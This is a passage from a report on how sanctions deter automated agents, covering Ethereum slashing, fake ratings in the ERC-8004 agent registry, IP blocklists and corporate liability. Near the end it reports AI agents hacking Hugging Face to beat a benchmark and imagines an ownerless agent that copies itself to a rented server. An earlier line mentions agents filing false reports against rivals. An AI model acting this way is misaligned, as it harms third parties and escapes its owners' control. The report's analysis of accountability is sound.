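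The same honest dealer sold under every name, so the experiment can't show whether the premium deters cheating. A rough calculation suggests that it might deter some kinds. Suppose a seller gains $10 by keeping the postcards after the buyer has paid. If that one theft destroyed the seller's reputation, the seller would lose $1.20 on each later sale, and nine sales would cancel the gain. A dealer who lists dozens of lots a week would reach that point quickly. But one more negative rating lowers a score of 2,000 only to 1,999, so the premium gives an established seller much less reason to avoid cheating occasionally than to avoid cheating every buyer.

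### Deposits that a program can take

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Its *validators* are programs that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on blocks that others propose. To run one, an owner deposits at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. The network pays validators for voting correctly and on time. For certain offences, it destroys part of the deposit and removes the validator, a penalty called *slashing*.

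*Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, part of Ethereum's official documentation, lists three offences for validators: proposing two different blocks for the same time slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" another and would effectively change history. In each case, the validator signs two contradictory messages with its own key. These messages prove the offence, so a program can decide the case, and a rival can't invent a violation without stealing the key. This largely prevents false reports like those Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed against their competitors.

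Ethereum rewards the validator that includes proof of a violation in a block, but not whoever found the evidence. According to *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's technical handbook at eth2book.info, the code allows for a reward to the finder, but the validator building the block could copy the report and claim that reward too. Volunteers have been enough so far, because a single working detector can serve the whole network. The second-order free-rider problem is much less serious when one enforcer is enough and enforcement takes few resources.

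The penalty has three parts:

1. The validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its deposit, which is about 0.008 ETH on a deposit of 32.
2. Its removal takes about 36 days. During that time it earns no rewards for voting and pays the same penalties as a validator that has stopped working. In eth2book.info's example of a network with 500,000 validators, these add up to about 0.083 ETH.
3. On day 18 it pays a "correlation penalty" that depends on how many other validators the network has slashed around the same time.

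If B is the validator's deposit, T is the total of all active deposits, and S is the total of those slashed in the 18 days before and after the validator's own offence, the third part is

min(B, 3SB/T).

Each offender loses 3% of its deposit if the network slashes 1% of all deposits in that period, and its entire deposit if the network slashes a third. A lone offender pays almost nothing under this formula, so its total loss is less than 0.1 ETH, or about 0.3% of its deposit, excluding missed income.

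The penalty increases when more validators contradict themselves together, because one alone can do little harm but a large group might be trying to rewrite the ledger. Most graduated sanctions instead increase when the same agent offends again. Unlike the law merchant's judge, the program doesn't need the offender's cooperation to collect, since it already controls the deposit.

### Most known offenders made a mistake

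The known cases suggest that the three offences are usually accidental, although the official documentation describes them as "very difficult to do accidentally" and a sign of malicious intent. According to eth2book.info, as far as anyone can determine, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same validator on two computers at once. Operators may set up a second computer as a backup, but if both are running, they can sign conflicting votes. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators.

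A large incident in September 2025 fits this pattern. Unlock Blockchain, a trade publication, reports that the network slashed 39 validators after routine maintenance at one company, Ankr, and a migration at another, Allnodes, accidentally created duplicates. In a network of a million equal validators, the correlation penalty for slashing 39 of them together would add only about 0.01% of the deposit to each one's loss.

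As of June 2026, Rated, a company that tracks validators, listed 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents on its *Slashings* page. Subtracting the page's totals for different periods gives the following breakdown.

| Validators run by the operator | Slashed before June 2024 | June 2024 to June 2025 | June 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 | 242 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
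| 100 to 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 to 100 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Individual owners | 165 | 36 | 26 |
| Total | 431 | 50 | 92 |

The last two columns allow a crude test of deterrence, because Ethereum changed the penalty between them. According to Rated's *Slashing penalties*, the Electra upgrade in May 2025 cut the immediate loss from 1/32 of the deposit to 1/4096. For a 32-ETH deposit, the loss fell from 1 ETH to about 0.008 ETH.

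The number of slashed validators rose from 50 to 92 in the following year, but 50 of the 92 belonged to operators with 100 to 1,000 validators, a group that includes Ankr. Among all other operators the number fell from 50 to 42, and among individual owners it fell from 36 to 26. The larger fine therefore doesn't seem to have prevented many offences. This evidence is weak because there were few incidents, the number of validators may have changed, and the other parts of the penalty remained.

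Someone who duplicates a validator by accident isn't weighing the fine against a gain, so the deterrence condition from the start of the report doesn't apply directly. A fine can still make operators more careful. The largest operators had 242 validators slashed before June 2024 and one in the next two years, perhaps because they learned from their losses or because the software improved. In eth2book.info, Edgington argues that the old 1-ETH penalty only punished small owners for setting up their computers badly, which he considers unduly harsh.

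It is even harder to tell whether the threat of heavier penalties deters large groups of attackers. None of the known slashings came from an attempt to rewrite the ledger. The threat may explain this, but there might have been no such attack even without slashing, because standard validator software never signs contradictory messages when it runs normally, and owners with large deposits would lose money if an attack reduced the value of ether.

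Heavier penalties can also keep out honest participants. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024), a theoretical analysis, separates the effect of slashing on existing validators, who have more to lose by attacking, from its effect on people deciding whether to join. If stricter rules put off enough honest owners, the network becomes less secure.

Rules that a program can check also leave out many kinds of harm. In October 2026, the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators after a security incident, according to Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*. An outside researcher found that rewards from 18 of its validators had gone to an unknown account. The diverted rewards were worth less than $1,000, but diverting much more would not have broken any of the three rules either, because a validator doesn't contradict itself by sending a payment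 to the wrong account. The company had to notice the problem and withdraw the validators itself.

Some blockchains punish a validator's backers as well as the validator. Polkadot's *Offenses and slashes* page lists slashing (taking away stake), disabling and a lower reputation among the possible penalties for a validator. When the network slashes a validator, the nominators who back it with their own money also lose between 0.01% and 100% of their stake, depending on the offence. This gives nominators a reason to choose validators carefully, but it also punishes them for mistakes they could not have prevented. Reforms planned for 2026 may change how much they can lose.

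### A public registry of AI agents

Most offences by a trading agent are harder to prove than two contradictory signatures. To judge the quality of a seller's work, a buyer usually has to rely on information from other buyers. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for storing this information on Ethereum and similar blockchains, so that agents from different companies could check one another before trading.

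The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The reputation registry records feedback from clients. The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats the job and stands to lose a deposit if it cheats. De Rossi and colleagues leave the rules for those deposits to whoever runs the checks, so the registries themselves impose no material penalty.

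In the draft of August 2025, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it. The version that launched on Ethereum in January 2026 lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and operators. The earlier rule would have made it harder for strangers to slander an agent, but would also have given the agent some control over who could review it. Neither version requires proof that the reviewer paid for anything.

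*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
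| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of giving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. An exchange or a platform can fund many unrelated customers, so a shared source doesn't prove fraud. But some of the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels each time. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

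Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Even honest ratings are hard to combine. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average of whatever ratings the user selects, and a rating can be almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

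Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but a single extra rating of 100 would still lift the median agent above 90. The standard advises users to count only reviewers they trust. Users who don't know the reviewers would need a way to judge them, and the services meant to provide one have not yet appeared.

The owner of a registered agent can also sell its identity, because each identity is a transferable token. The ratings stay with the identity, so a dishonest buyer could acquire a good record. But an owner who plans to leave the market has a reason to stay honest, since a clean record would sell for more. Which effect is stronger would depend on whether clients notice the sale and discount the earlier ratings.

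All this makes the registry a poor guide to whom to trust, but the study can't show whether ratings deter cheating. The researchers didn't measure whether clients choose agents by their ratings, or whether false ratings have cost anyone money. There may not have been much to steal yet. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. They note that this is 259 times the cost of a false rating, but an agent's past income doesn't measure how much an attacker could gain by changing its score.

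The validation registry might have provided stronger evidence, but it wasn't yet running on any of the three main networks. Scores on different blockchains were also unrelated, so an agent with a bad record on one could look trustworthy on another.

### Blocking an internet address

Websites and mail servers often refuse connections from internet addresses with a bad history, which lets them exclude programs without knowing who runs them. Many use lists that outside organisations compile from reports of spam and attacks. These organisations decide which addresses to list, and the sites that use the lists block them.

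Blocking an IP address penalizes everyone who uses it. Customers of a mobile network or a cloud company may share an address, and a cloud company can give a new customer one that a spammer used last week. If 50 agents share an address and one of them attacks a website, blocking the address also blocks the other 49, and the attacker may return within minutes from a different address.

Blocking an agent because of its neighbours' behaviour is a weak deterrent for that agent, because an agent that expects to be blocked anyway loses nothing more by misbehaving. Blocking can work better on the company that provides the address. If sites refuse connections from all of its customers, the company has a strong reason to find the spammer and close its account.

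### Does the sanction reach the agent or its owner?

In systems that penalize validators or rate agents, deterrence depends largely on an owner who suffers the loss and can change the program. A validator program won't become more careful after losing ether, but its operator might change how it runs its computers. Likewise, a low rating on an agent registry won't by itself deter an agent that doesn't consider its future income when it chooses how to act.

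In 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to beat a benchmark that often set impossible tasks. In an opinion article for *Fortune*, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, P.A. Lopez (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. The lawsuit came months after the breach and couldn't deprive the agents of the good benchmark result they had been pursuing. It can affect later agents only if OpenAI changes how it trains them, what it allows them to access or how closely it monitors them.

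Lopez argues that the case shows liability can work, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and California knew whom to sue. That is a reasonable argument about finding a defendant, but California had only filed the suit, so there was no penalty yet. One case also can't show how many breaches the fear of being sued has prevented.

Liability gives a company a reason to pay for safeguards if they cost less than the expected penalty they avoid. Suppose safeguards cost 100 and reduce the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 2%. The company saves money by paying for them if a breach would cost it more than 1,250, since 8% of 1,250 is 100. If victims can trace the agents to the company only half the time, the penalty has to be more than 2,500. The company needs to know which safeguards work, but not how to make each agent fear punishment.

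Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project in November, is meant to help people trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, much as domain names and security certificates help identify who runs a website.

Neither would help much with an agent that has no owner. Lopez imagines one called Lucy, which has copied itself to a rented server and holds money that only it controls. Nobody has documented such an agent, though Lopez thinks current technology would allow one. Lopez proposes a credit system for AI agents. Lopez founded and runs the AI Rights Institute, which works on legal and economic frameworks for AI accountability, and so has an interest in promoting that kind of solution.

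A credit record could restrain Lucy if companies that rent out servers or process payments checked it and refused agents with bad records. Lucy would also have to care about continuing to use those services, and be unable to get a clean record by copying itself. A deposit would avoid some of these difficulties. Ethereum's program can take a validator's ether even if the owner is unknown or doesn't exist, so a market could demand a deposit from Lucy before letting it trade. The market would still need a reliable way to prove what Lucy had done, and the deposit would deter Lucy only if Lucy valued it more than whatever it could gain by breaking the rules.
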